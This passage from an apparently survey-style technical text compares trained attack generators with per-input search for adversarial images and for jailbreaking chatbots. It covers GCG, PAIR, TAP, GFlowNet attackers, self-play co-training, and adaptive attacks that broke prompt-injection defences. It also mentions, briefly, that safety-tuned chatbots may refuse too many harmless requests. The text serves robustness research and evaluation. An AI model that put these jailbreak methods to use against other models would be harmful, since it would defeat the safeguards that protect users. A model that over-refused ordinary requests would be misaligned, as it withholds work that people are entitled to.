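Stable-GFlowNet found the most distinct successes, but Jailbreak-R1 was far more varied by both other measures. Nearly all of Jailbreak-R1's successes were distinct, compared with about one in seven for Stable-GFlowNet. Jailbreak-R1's success rate was low partly because its developers had trained it against several other models, and Kwon and colleagues did not retrain it on this target.

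The number of tries can decide which attacker looks best. If a single try finds distinct attack $k$ with probability $q_k$, the expected number of distinct successes after $n$ independent tries is

$$\sum_k \big(1-(1-q_k)^n\big).$$

Suppose one attacker succeeds on 90 percent of tries, always using one of three equally likely attacks, while another succeeds on 10 percent of tries but spreads its successes evenly over 200 attacks. After ten tries, the first has found 2.9 distinct attacks on average and the second 1.0. After 1,000 tries, the first has found 3 and the second about 79.

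The number of distinct attacks also depends on how prompts are grouped. On the same set of prompts, the standard grouping method found 107 distinct attacks for Stable-GFlowNet and 78 for Jailbreak-R1. A method that counts only dense clusters found 81 and 8, probably because it treats isolated prompts as noise.

Averages over pairs of prompts have a different weakness. If half of an attacker's prompts are copies of one text and the other half are copies of a second text at a distance of 1 from the first, the average distance is about 0.5, although there are only two attacks. A hundred different attacks, each at a distance of 0.4 from every other, would score lower.

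Word overlap can miss narrowing, because an attacker can keep rewording one idea without raising the overlap. In Tava's runs, prompts for the same request shared almost no three-word sequences before training, and that hardly changed. But the embedding distance between them fell from 0.211 to 0.109 in the run with a changing target.

Embedding distance is also flawed, because longer texts tend to have closer embeddings. In Tava's first three runs, the prompts grew longer during training. Comparing only prompts of similar length raised the final spreads from 0.61–0.63 to 0.68–0.72, so length caused part of the apparent narrowing.

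These weaknesses become more serious once a measure is part of the reward. Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker can easily increase its measured variety by adding arbitrary text, so they penalized length. Their curiosity-trained attacker scored as fairly varied, but its prompts looked much the same to a human reader. Attackers do best on the measure they train on. For example, rewarding variety of style raised the style-variety score from 0.38 to 0.48 but slightly lowered overall variety. A more trustworthy test would use a measure not used in training and have people read a sample of the attacks.

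### A fair comparison with restarted search

These experiments compare trained attackers mainly with one another and with untrained models, so they do little to test the common claim that generators are more varied than per-input optimization. The natural comparison is with a per-input search restarted from many random points. Restarted PGD on images finds widely separated solutions, which suggests that such a search may also be quite varied.

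A fair test of a trained attacker against per-input search would use the same requests, target and judge for both, and give them the same total computation, including the attacker's training. It would report the number of distinct successes on each request as the number of tries increases, because the ranking of attackers can change with the number of tries. If the search starts from random points, the trained attacker should also sample at random.

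It is hard to guess whether Stable-GFlowNet or GCG would find more distinct successful attacks in the same computing time. Kwon and colleagues trained Stable-GFlowNet in 2 to 2.5 hours on four GPUs, or at most ten GPU-hours. Paulus and colleagues reported 20 minutes per GCG search, so the same computing time would allow about 30 searches. If each search gave one distinct success, GCG would find 30, far fewer than Stable-GFlowNet's 134. However, GCG's total might be several times higher, because Paulus and colleagues attacked larger models on different hardware, and Liao and Sun found that one search can pass through many successful suffixes.

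Differences in readability also make the comparison harder. Random strings of tokens share almost no wording, so nonsense suffixes would look very varied when measured by word overlap, even if they all exploited the same weakness. Limiting both methods to readable prompts would remove some of that advantage. A more direct test would train the target to refuse the attacks from one restart, then check how many attacks from the other restarts still worked. If most failed, the restarts had found the same weakness repeatedly. This test would also work on a trained attacker's prompts, and it wouldn't depend on how similar the texts look.

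## Why generated attacks are often more regular, readable and reusable

Generated attacks tend to look smoother or read more naturally than attacks found by per-input search, and they often work on new inputs and models. These qualities come mostly from what the attacker searches through, such as the possible outputs of a pretrained image or language model. A per-input search through the same outputs produces similar attacks. Training one network on many inputs has the narrower effect of favoring patterns that work on many of them.

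### Separating amortization from its material

AdvPrompter amortizes the search and starts from a pretrained language model, while GCG does neither. Separating the effects of these two differences requires comparing four cases, covering every combination of the two.

| | Fresh search for each input | One trained network for all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No pretrained generative model | PGD on pixels, GCG on tokens | Baluja and Fischer's generators, AdvGAN |
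| Pretrained generative model | Latent search for images, PAIR and TAP for text | AT-GAN for images, AdvPrompter and IHO for text |

Attacks in both cases in the right-hand column should look natural if amortization is the cause, and those in both cases in the bottom row should if the pretrained model is. Text attackers usually start from a pretrained language model, so there is no good text example of the top-right case, amortization without a pretrained model.

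### Searching through an image model

A generative model such as a GAN turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Small changes to the code usually give another image that resembles the training data. An attacker can therefore search over codes instead of pixels, which Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, write as

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(z)) \neq f(x).$$

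The search needs no gradients. A network $I$ first finds a code for an existing image $x$. The search then samples 5,000 codes close to that code, turns each into an image with the generative model $G$, and submits the images to the target $f$. If none changes the target's output, it samples from a slightly wider range.

The changes are easy to interpret. One search dimmed the vertical stroke of a handwritten 5, and the classifier labeled it a 3. Another sharpened the roof and narrowed the building in an image of a church, and the classifier labeled it a tower. Zhao, Dua and Singh also applied the method to sentences, using a model that converts text to continuous codes and back. The results were grammatical but sometimes strayed far from the original. For example, a sentence about walking a dog became one about winning a race.

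*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) creates new images instead of altering existing ones. The search starts from a random code and looks nearby for one that produces an image the target misclassifies but a second classifier labels as intended. Without a penalty that keeps the code near its random start, every search for a given class might end at the same image, so per-input search can also collapse onto one solution.

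They compared their images with PGD's on a digit classifier with a proof of resistance to small changes. They raised PGD's budget until the two attacks succeeded about equally often, at 86.0 percent for PGD and 86.6 percent for latent search. Online workers then saw each attack image beside a real one and tried to pick out the fake. They identified 92.9 percent of PGD's images and 76.8 percent of the latent-search images, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The latent-search images were far from perfect, but they looked more natural than PGD's, even though the method did not train a network to attack the target.

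Looking natural didn't make the generated images transfer well. Song and colleagues took images made to fool one hardened digit classifier and tried them on five others, which still classified 77.1 to 95.1 percent correctly. When the search could also add pixel noise, accuracy fell further on four of the five, in one case from 84.3 to 63.0 percent.

### Smooth changes can still look wrong

*Latent Transfer Attack* (LTA; Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) searches the latent space of the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Each of the 150 steps decodes the current latent code into an image, resizes and crops the image in four random ways, and adjusts the code to raise the average loss. The resulting changes vary gradually across the image, with less pixel-to-pixel noise than those of ordinary searches.

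Eight people then looked at single images and judged whether each was original or modified. The table shows how often they called an image original, alongside the attack's average success rate on nine classifiers, including the ResNet-50 used to create it.

| Images | Judged original | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.5% | not applicable |
| DiffAttack, search through a diffusion model | 57.0% | 51.1% |
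| GI-FGSM, pixel search | 19.2% | 52.2% |
| LTA, search through an autoencoder | 19.0% | 89.9% |
| P2FA, search guided by internal features | 11.5% | 83.4% |

People noticed LTA's smooth changes about as easily as GI-FGSM's noise. DiffAttack looked the most natural but was the weakest.

The size of the changes is probably part of the reason. LTA penalizes changes above 16 on the 0-to-255 scale but doesn't forbid them. Its images had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.26 decibels, where a higher value means a smaller change. If every pixel stayed within 16, no image could score below

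$$20\log_{10}\frac{255}{16} \approx 24.05.$$

At least some of LTA's images must therefore exceed the limit. Larger changes would make the attack stronger and easier to see, so we can't credit LTA's lead in transfer to smoothness alone.

### Chatbots that revise one prompt at a time

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), both from 2023, are the closest text equivalents of latent search. In PAIR, an ordinary chatbot writes a prompt for one request, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. The chatbot then uses the reply and score to revise the prompt. In TAP, the chatbot writes several revisions at each step. TAP discards those that no longer match the request, sends the rest to the target, and continues from the prompts with the highest scores.

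Neither method changes the attacker's weights, and both start over for each request. Their prompts are readable because they come from a model trained on ordinary language. The attacker has general knowledge from pretraining and instructions on how to attack, but it has not learned from a set of earlier attacks on the target.

Researchers usually measure fluency by perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, it is

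$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is a language model's probability for the next token. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

Paulus and colleagues measured the perplexity of suffixes used against Vicuna-7B at about 12 for AdvPrompter, about 80 for AutoDAN and more than 90,000 for GCG. AutoDAN runs a new search for a readable prompt on each input, so it amortizes nothing, yet on a logarithmic scale its perplexity is nearly four fifths of the way from GCG's to AdvPrompter's. The remaining difference can't be confidently attributed to amortization, because AdvPrompter also uses a different search and a different readability term.

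AmpleGCG and some of Kwon and colleagues' attackers produce gibberish, which shows that training a generator is not enough to make attacks readable, even when it starts from a pretrained model. Training must also keep the generator close to the pretrained model's ordinary output, or use readable examples.

### What training on many inputs adds

A network that attacks many inputs with one set of weights receives a gradient from each input. Suppose an attacker trains on four images and can make three changes: faint stripes, change A and change B. The table shows how much one unit of each change raises the loss. A negative number means the opposite change would raise the loss.

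| Image | Background | Stripes | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | +1 | +3 | −3 |
| 2 | Dark | +1 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | Light | +1 | +3 | +3 |
| 4 | Dark | +1 | −3 | +3 |
| Sum | | +4 | 0 | 0 |

If a per-input search can use one unit of each change, it gains 7 on every image, with 6 of that coming from A and B. A network that must give every image the same output receives the gradients in the bottom row. The larger effects of A and B cancel across images, so the network learns the stripes, which gain only 1 per image.

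A generator can do better by using the background. Let $u$ be $+1$ for a light background and $-1$ for a dark one, and let the generator's output for change $j$ be $b_j + w_j u$. If $h_j$ is the entry in the table, the gradient for $w_j$ is the sum of $u h_j$ over the images. For A and B, this gives

$$3+3+3+3 = 12 \quad \text{and} \quad -3+3+3-3 = 0.$$

The generator therefore learns to apply A in one direction on light backgrounds and in the other on dark ones, which raises its gain to 4 per image. It never learns B, because the right direction for B is unrelated to the background. Amortization thus favours changes that help on every image, or whose right direction depends on something the generator can recognize.

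With more images, the cancellation is only approximate. If the direction of B is random, its summed gradient typically grows with the square root of the number of images, while the stripes' summed gradient grows proportionally. Over 100 images, the total is 100 for the stripes and typically about 30 for B. Over 10,000 images, it is 10,000 for the stripes and about 300 for B.

Training on many inputs makes a pattern reusable on new inputs, but not necessarily on new models. A weakness peculiar to one target model may appear on every image, in which case training reinforces it. This fits the poor transfer of Baluja and Fischer's generators, and perhaps the slightly weaker transfer of SPARK with separate weights for each pass.

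### Amortizing the same attack

The best test of amortization would keep the attack's objective fixed and change only how the attacker solves it. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) came close in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*. For each image, they learned a distribution of perturbations, with a mean and a spread for every pixel. The objective was the average loss over the distribution plus an entropy bonus, which keeps the distribution from shrinking to a single perturbation.

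One version of the attack optimizes the means and spreads separately for each image, while the other trains a convolutional generator to predict them. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that three classifiers still labelled correctly, with a budget of 8.

| Classifier | PGD, 20 steps | Separate distributions | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.24 |
| Trained on PGD attacks | 50.03 | 49.97 | 50.46 |
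| Trained on separate distributions | 52.18 | 51.96 | 52.71 |

The generator trailed per-input optimization by 9 points on the undefended classifier but by less than 1 on the hardened ones. Adversarial training may have removed many weaknesses that differ from image to image, leaving shared ones that a generator can learn. Dong and colleagues suggest that a generator can learn structure common to many perturbations, but they didn't test whether this explains the smaller gap. All attacks are also less effective against hardened classifiers, which would narrow the gap anyway.

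In the same experiment, perturbations sampled from the separate distributions were more varied than those from PGD restarts, lying 1.95 apart on average compared with 1.56. The objective's entropy bonus can explain the extra variety, but amortization can't, because this version optimized each image separately.

AT-GAN makes a similar comparison possible for attacks through a pretrained GAN. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, began with a GAN trained on ordinary images, copied its generator and retrained the copy to fool a target. The copy minimizes

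$$\alpha L_{\text{fool}} + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\|G_0(z,y) + \rho - G_\phi(z,y)\|\big],$$

where $G_0$ is the original generator, $G_\phi$ is the copy, $y$ is the intended label and $\rho$ is a little random noise. The second term keeps the attack close to the image that the original GAN would have made from the same code. It does much the same job as a KL penalty does for a language model. After training, any random code gives an attack in one pass, with none of the searching that Song and colleagues needed.

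On average, AT-GAN fooled adversarially trained classifiers more often than PGD or the latent search. Unlike PGD, it didn't have to keep its images near existing photographs, so that comparison is uneven. The comparison with latent search is fairer, and it suggests that amortization can keep the strength of such an attack while saving computation. But AT-GAN's realism comes from the original GAN, which it starts as a copy of. Wang, He and colleagues prove that if the copy's images approach the original's for every latent code, the distribution of attacks approaches that of the original GAN. That result applies in the limit of very small changes, where the generator has little room to attack.

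### The bias of convolutional networks

Generators trained from scratch can produce regular patterns too, partly because many are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position, so it gives the same output across a flat area of an image, except near the edges. Many generators also work on a coarse grid and enlarge the result, which can repeat a small pattern across the image. It is much harder for such a network to give every pixel an unrelated value.

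Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky measured this bias in *Deep Image Prior* (2017). They trained a convolutional network, starting from random weights, to reproduce one noisy photograph. The network fitted the picture sooner than the noise, so stopping early removed much of the noise. On nine colour photographs, the output after 1,800 steps had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 29.2 decibels against the clean originals. Noise of the strength they used gives about 20.2 decibels, so the network removed roughly seven eighths of the squared error.

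The network trained on a single image each time, so its preference for smooth structure came from its architecture. An attack generator starts training with a similar preference. Longer training can weaken this preference, just as it would eventually have led the network to reproduce the noise.

### Do generated perturbations transfer better?

Researchers often say that generated attacks transfer better than per-input attacks. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) credits generative models with higher success rates, better transfer and smaller perturbations. *NAT* (2025), which presents a generator, argues that per-input attacks transfer poorly between very different architectures.

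A large benchmark supports this only for simple per-input attacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested more than a hundred methods with a standard budget of 16. The table averages their success rates over three convolutional classifiers, four vision transformers (which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another) and five defences. The averages exclude ResNet-50, the model on which the benchmark normally makes its attacks.

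| Attack | Convolutional | Transformers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, plain per-input search | 29.3 | 12.3 | 24.6 |
| MI-FGSM, with momentum | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| CDTP, generator | 97.8 | 60.8 | 54.3 |
| LTP, generator | 99.0 | 78.9 | 52.7 |
| MEF, search for flat peaks | 93.6 | 81.6 | 60.3 |
| OPS, search with random transformations | 98.7 | 94.8 | 82.0 |

LTP, the best generator, beat plain search by a wide margin and was slightly ahead of OPS on convolutional classifiers, but OPS was far ahead on transformers and defences. On ViT, the transformer that resisted most attacks best, OPS succeeded 90.6 percent of the time and LTP 53.5 percent, so a large difference in architecture doesn't generally prevent per-input search from working. Wang, Ge and colleagues don't state which model each generator trained against, so small differences between generators and searches mean little.

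The strongest searches also use a form of averaging. MEF combines gradients from points around the current image, and OPS combines them over random transformations and perturbations. Features of the loss that appear only at one exact point tend to cancel, as B did in the example. Unlike a generator, which averages over many images, these searches average over many versions of one image. This needs no training but takes more computation for each attack.

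Amortization and material are easy to confuse, as the benchmark's categories show. The benchmark lists DiffAttack among attacks that train a generator, but DiffAttack searches the latent space of an existing diffusion model for each image. DiffAttack's average success rate in the benchmark was 48.2 percent, compared with 75.1 percent for LTP.

Results for targeted attacks are mixed too. *Everywhere Attack* compares two generators with six improved searches, using attacks made on ResNet-50 for ten target labels. On other classifiers, the generator TTP succeeded 59.8 percent of the time, and C-GSP, which handles all ten labels with one network, 47.3 percent. The searches' success rates ranged from 40.2 to 75.5 percent. The best search mixes in internal features from other images in the batch, so it also uses information from more than one input.

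Generators' success rates fall more than those of per-input searches when the perturbation budget shrinks. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, halving the budget from 16 to 8 made TTP less successful than per-input search and cut C-GSP's average success rate from 51.5 to 6.3 percent. The paper attributes this to the generators' reliance on recognizable patterns of the target class, which are harder to fit into a small perturbation.

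Regular patterns aren't necessary for transfer either. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* compares close-up views of the noise from several per-input attacks. Three attacks, including PGN and GRA, produced less regular noise with fewer continuous grooves. In the benchmark, PGN and GRA had average success rates of 70.6 and 67.9 percent, about two and a half times the rate of plain search.

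Shaar and colleagues tested smoothness more directly by blurring LTA's changes to the latent code every ten steps. Alone, this lowered average success from 96.8 to 82.0 percent. It also roughly halved the squared size of the change to the image, so the smaller change, rather than the smoothness, may explain the drop.

### Reusing an attack without a generator

A per-input search can even produce a reusable attack from a single input. *Everywhere Attack* describes a test that starts from a uniform grey image and optimizes a perturbation until the classifier gives the image a chosen label. The attacker then adds the same perturbation to 1,000 photographs not used in the search. On VGG-16, an average of 64.9 percent of the photographs received the chosen label. The grey image has no details that the perturbation could build on, so the perturbation itself has to contain a pattern that the classifier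 recognizes.

The everywhere method changes the search's objective to attack separate blocks of the image as well as the whole. This made the pattern more repetitive and raised the success rate on VGG-16 to 70.5 percent. On a hardened ResNet-50, the ordinary search for "chickadee" produced one large bird, while the everywhere method produced at least four small ones.

This kind of reuse depends heavily on the target model. The same two searches succeeded on 20.7 and 25.1 percent of photographs with ResNet-50, but on only 3.6 and 5.0 percent with Inception-v3. A fixed pattern can't be adjusted to each photograph, which also limited Poursaeed and colleagues' universal perturbations in targeted attacks.

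## Testing and training a model against a generator

A generator's attacks can prove that a model is vulnerable, but if they fail, the model may still be vulnerable to other attacks. A developer who tests or trains a model against a weak generator can therefore end up with a defence that stops that generator and little else. Training image classifiers against a generator has produced real resistance when the generator had access to the classifier's gradients. Training language models on generated attacks also helps against unfamiliar attacks, but usually less than against attacks from the generator used in training.

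### What a failed attack proves

Let $R(a)$ be a classifier's robust accuracy under attack $a$, meaning the share of inputs it still gets right, and let $R^*$ be the share for which no permitted change causes a mistake. If $a$ breaks an input, a perfect search would break it too, so for every attack

$$R^* \le R(a).$$

Measured robustness is close to true robustness only if the attack is close to the worst case, so a generator with a large amortization gap makes a model look more robust than it is. The invented figures below, in percent of images classified correctly, show how this can mislead a developer.

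| Invented classifier | No attack | Weak generator | Thorough search | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Trained against the generator | 94 | 88 | 5 | 4 |
| Trained against search | 87 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

A developer who tests only with the generator would choose the second classifier, which seems to have gained 58 points. When tested with search, it has gained 3 points, and the third classifier is far better.

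The last column counts an image as correct only if the classifier survives both attacks on it. Dong and colleagues score their classifiers this way. If $f$ is the classifier and $a(x_i)$ is image $i$ after attack $a$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a}\, \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big],$$

where each term is 1 if the classifier is right after every attack and 0 otherwise. Adding a weak attack to the set can only bring the score closer to the truth, so a generator is worth including even when search is stronger on average.

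Real classifiers show the same pattern as the invented ones. Dong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on one-step gradient attacks. It kept 79.86 percent accuracy under a one-step attack but only 0.12 percent under 20-step PGD. Testing with PGD can also overestimate robustness. Another defended classifier kept 68.81 percent accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, but only 37.45 percent under an attack that pushes the classifier's internal features for an image towards those for an image from another class. That attack made 200 attempts per image, each with a different target image.

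With chatbots, testers often report how many tries failed. If a trained attacker fails on 1,000 independent tries, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its success rate per try is below 0.3 percent, because $(1-0.003)^{1000}$ is about 0.05. But this limit applies only to that attacker, and a kind of prompt it never writes might work every time. Two defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, let through as little as 1 percent of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues later broke both with an adapted search.

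### Putting a generator inside adversarial training

Running PGD on every image makes adversarial training slow. A generator can make the attacks instead, and the two networks then train together on

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x + g_\phi(x,y), y)\big].$$

For each batch of images, the generator produces perturbations and the classifier computes its loss on the altered images. One update adjusts the generator's weights $\phi$ to raise that loss, and another adjusts the classifier's weights $\theta$ to lower it.

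Because of the amortization gap, training against a generator lowers an underestimate of the classifier's worst-case loss. This estimate can fall because the classifier becomes robust, or because it changes so that this generator's attacks stop working while others still succeed.

In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested three generators on CIFAR-10. The first received only the image. The second also received the classifier's gradient for that image. The third used such a gradient twice, first to produce a perturbation and then to correct it. The table gives accuracy in percent and the time for one pass through the training images.

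| Classifier trained on | Seconds per pass | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 1,311 | 87.30 | 47.04 | not reported |
| Generator, image only | 294 | 94.53 | 0.01 | not reported |
| Generator, image and gradient | 618 | 85.84 | 51.17 | 47.72 |
| Generator, two gradient steps | 805 | 85.35 | 54.32 | 52.12 |

The image-only generator was the fastest but gave no protection, likely because it lacked up-to-date information about the classifier. The classifier changes with every update, and an image-only generator can adapt only through slow changes to its own weights, whereas a fresh gradient reflects the classifier as it is now. Jia and colleagues saw the same failure when their generator received only the image.

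The two generators that worked are semi-amortized. Computing the gradients takes time, but training against these generators still took only about half to three fifths as long as PGD training.

The classifiers also resisted attacks not used in training almost as well as they resisted their own generators. The classifier trained with one gradient kept 49.68 percent accuracy against its own generator and 47.72 percent against 100-step PGD. The two-step version kept 52.71 and 52.12 percent. Such a small difference isn't guaranteed, since *Machine vs Machine* (2017), which trained a classifier against an attack network, concluded that learned attacks and gradient attacks are different classes.

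The comparison with PGD training is less certain, because Jiang and colleagues took the 47.04 percent from Mądry and colleagues' results instead of training that classifier themselves. They did train a PGD classifier on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels. Its accuracy under 100-step PGD was 22.06 percent, compared with 29.75 percent for the classifier trained against the two-step generator. However, Dong and colleagues could not reproduce the results of an earlier version of the method.

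### Adversarial Distributional Training

Dong and colleagues made the most direct comparison between per-input and amortized attacks as training material. Their method, Adversarial Distributional Training (2020), trains the classifier on samples from the same perturbation distributions that they used as attacks. In one version, the distribution is optimized separately for each image. In a second, a generator predicts the distribution. In a third, a generator turns the image and random numbers directly into a perturbation. Both generators also receive the classifier's gradient at the original image and at the image after a one-step attack.

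The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. The last column gives the share of images that the model classified correctly under all six attacks. For the bottom row, Dong and colleagues ran the earlier method themselves, with the same training settings as their own method.

| Classifier trained on | No attack | One-step attack | PGD, 100 steps | All six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
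| PGD | 86.91 | 58.30 | 49.40 | 48.26 |
| Separate distributions | 86.89 | 60.41 | 51.69 | 50.56 |
| Generator, mean and spread | 87.82 | 62.42 | 51.26 | 50.04 |
| Generator, random numbers | 88.00 | 64.89 | 51.23 | 49.81 |
| Jiang and colleagues' earlier method | 88.15 | 65.50 | 47.14 | not reported |

Amortization reduced robustness only slightly. Training with the first generator came within 0.52 points of training with separate optimization across all six attacks, and training with either generator beat PGD training. The methods ranked in the same order on two other image datasets. Dong and colleagues suspect that a generator of limited size can't learn the right distribution for every image.

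Using generators instead of optimizing a distribution for each image cut training time roughly tenfold. The optimization takes seven steps with five samples each, or 35 gradients per image, and made training take nearly five times as long as with PGD. Training with the generators was nearly twice as fast as with PGD.

The small loss in robustness varies with the training setup. Dong and colleagues also tried TRADES, a training loss that balances ordinary accuracy against stability under attack. With a low weight on stability, the generator version kept 50.78 percent accuracy under all attacks, compared with 49.05 percent for separate distributions. With a high weight, the two were nearly equal, at 54.09 and 54.21 percent. These are single figures without a spread between runs, so differences of half a point may be chance.

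The ranking in the one-step column is misleading, because Jiang and colleagues' earlier method comes first there but last under 100 steps of PGD. The classifiers trained with the newer generators also lose more accuracy between the two columns than those trained on per-input attacks, so generator training may protect somewhat better against quick attacks than thorough ones.

### Safety tuning on generated prompts

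A developer can also collect a trained attacker's prompts and teach a chatbot to refuse them. To test how far this protection extends, Kwon and colleagues paired prompts from each of several attackers with refusals and fine-tuned a separate copy of the same small chatbot on each set. Every attacker then sent 1,024 prompts to every copy. One set came from Rainbow Teaming, in which a language model not trained to attack fills a grid of topics and styles with attacks. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three trials.

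| Attacker | Original chatbot | Tuned on earlier GFlowNet | Tuned on Jailbreak-R1 | Tuned on Rainbow Teaming | Tuned on Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 93.8 | 4.7 | 19.9 | 64.1 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6 | 22.5 | 56.3 | 83.2 | 0.8 |

Tuning a chatbot on one attacker's prompts nearly always stopped that attacker. The chatbot tuned on Rainbow Teaming let through only 1.8 percent of Rainbow Teaming's attacks, but 83.2 percent of Stable-GFlowNet's. A developer who retested only with Rainbow Teaming would wrongly conclude that the chatbot resisted almost all attacks.

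A model tuned on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts blocked all of the earlier GFlowNet's attacks, but one tuned on the earlier GFlowNet's prompts still let through 22.5 percent of Stable-GFlowNet's. This fits with Stable-GFlowNet having found many more distinct successful prompts. Varied wording was not enough by itself. Jailbreak-R1's prompts were varied, but so few of them worked that Kwon and colleagues had to repeat those to get a training set of similar size.

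Some of the protection may come from training data other than the generated attacks. Every tuned copy also learned to refuse two existing collections of harmful requests, which Kwon and colleagues had used to prepare their attacker. This shared training might explain why every copy refused PPO's few attacks, including copies tuned on very different prompts. Kwon and colleagues don't report a copy tuned on those collections alone, which would show how much the generated prompts added.

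Kwon and colleagues present this as a test of transfer, so Stable-GFlowNet's 0.8 percent success rate on the chatbot copy tuned against it isn't the rate a newly trained attacker would reach. They also don't show that the tuned chatbots still answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. Accuracy on a general knowledge test hardly changed (60.4 percent before tuning and 60.2 after), but a chatbot can do well on that test and still refuse far too many requests.

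### Training attacker and defender together

When a defender is tuned on a fixed set of attacks, the attacks don't adapt as it improves. In co-training, the attacker keeps learning against the improving defender. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one language model plays both parts. As attacker, it rewrites a plain harmful or harmless request, and as defender, it answers the rewritten version. The attacker scores when the defender gives a harmful reply or refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

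Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simpler version of this game. A judge scores each reply from $-1$ to 1, with negative scores for unsafe replies and 0 for a plain refusal. The attacker wants a low score and the defender a high one. At equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, no prompt gets a negative average score. If one did, the attacker could send it every time, so the equilibrium score would be negative. But the defender could then do better by refusing everything and getting 0, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

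The guarantee covers only what the judge recognizes as unsafe, and it holds only if the attacker can find any possible prompt. An attacker that explores only a narrow range of prompts may stop improving, along with the defender, long before it can do this. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

The table compares self-play with training the defender on fixed attacks, using the 14-billion-parameter chatbot Qwen2.5-14B. It gives success rates in percent on three benchmarks of adversarial prompts. One of these, DAN, consists of handwritten role-play prompts. The last column measures chat quality, where higher is better.

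| Training | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Chat quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 21.0 |
| Fixed attacks and chat examples | 50.5 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 35.5 |
| Self-play and chat examples | 37.2 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 38.1 |

Self-play alone protected the model much better than training on fixed attacks, but both made it worse at ordinary conversation. Adding examples of good chat to the training data fixed this but reduced the safety gain, and self-play no longer had an advantage on DAN. Its advantage remained largest on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the plain requests used in training.

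During training, the defender that faced fixed attacks quickly became almost perfect against them, doing better than the self-play defender did against an attacker that kept changing. But it did worse than the self-play defender on the benchmarks, so progress against the training attacker is a poor guide to benchmark performance.

Liu and colleagues also tested the self-play chatbot against attacks that adapt to it. PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8 to 10.8 percent. The rate for AutoDAN, another per-prompt search (not the gradient-guided method of the same name that Paulus and colleagues tested), fell from 17.0 to 10.5 percent. The rate for X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76 to 66 percent. Training against a generator of single prompts helped against per-prompt search, but much less against multi-turn attacks. Liu and colleagues give no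 figures on these attacks for a defender trained on fixed attacks, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from co-training.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used separate attacker and defender models and updated them in turn, ten steps at a time. They trained the attacker alone first, because a defender facing a weak attacker wins too easily and learns little. With a 14-billion-parameter attacker, the attack success rate against a 7-billion-parameter defender fell from 18.8 to 4.7 percent on HarmBench and from 85.9 to 21.2 percent on WildJailbreak. On DAN, it fell only from 39.3 to 24.0 percent. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the drop was smaller there because the attacker had come to use only a small set of framings. They tried two ways of encouraging more varied word choice, but neither solved this, so they recommend rewarding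 new strategies instead.

Training an attacker and its target together doesn't reliably keep the attacks varied. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3 percent of its attacks, while under self-play no tactic exceeded 30 percent. But the attacks from Tava's attackers became less varied even when the target kept learning.

Training against a stronger attacker seems to produce a stronger defender. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the 14-billion-parameter attacker with a model half that size, the success rate of HarmBench attacks on the defender rose from 4.7 to 8.1 percent. The difference on DAN was 1.7 points, well within the variation between repeated runs.

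### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation that uses both a generator and per-input search should run both on the finished, defended model. Evaluators should retrain the generator on that model, as Dong and colleagues did when they attacked their classifiers. Evaluators should also report each attack's success rate and the share of inputs on which both attacks failed. If the defence was trained against an attacker, they should report results for that attacker separately from results for attackers not used in training.

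For text, a curve of attack success against the number of tries is more useful than a single success rate. Evaluators should also state whether they count every candidate the search tested as a try or only its final prompt.

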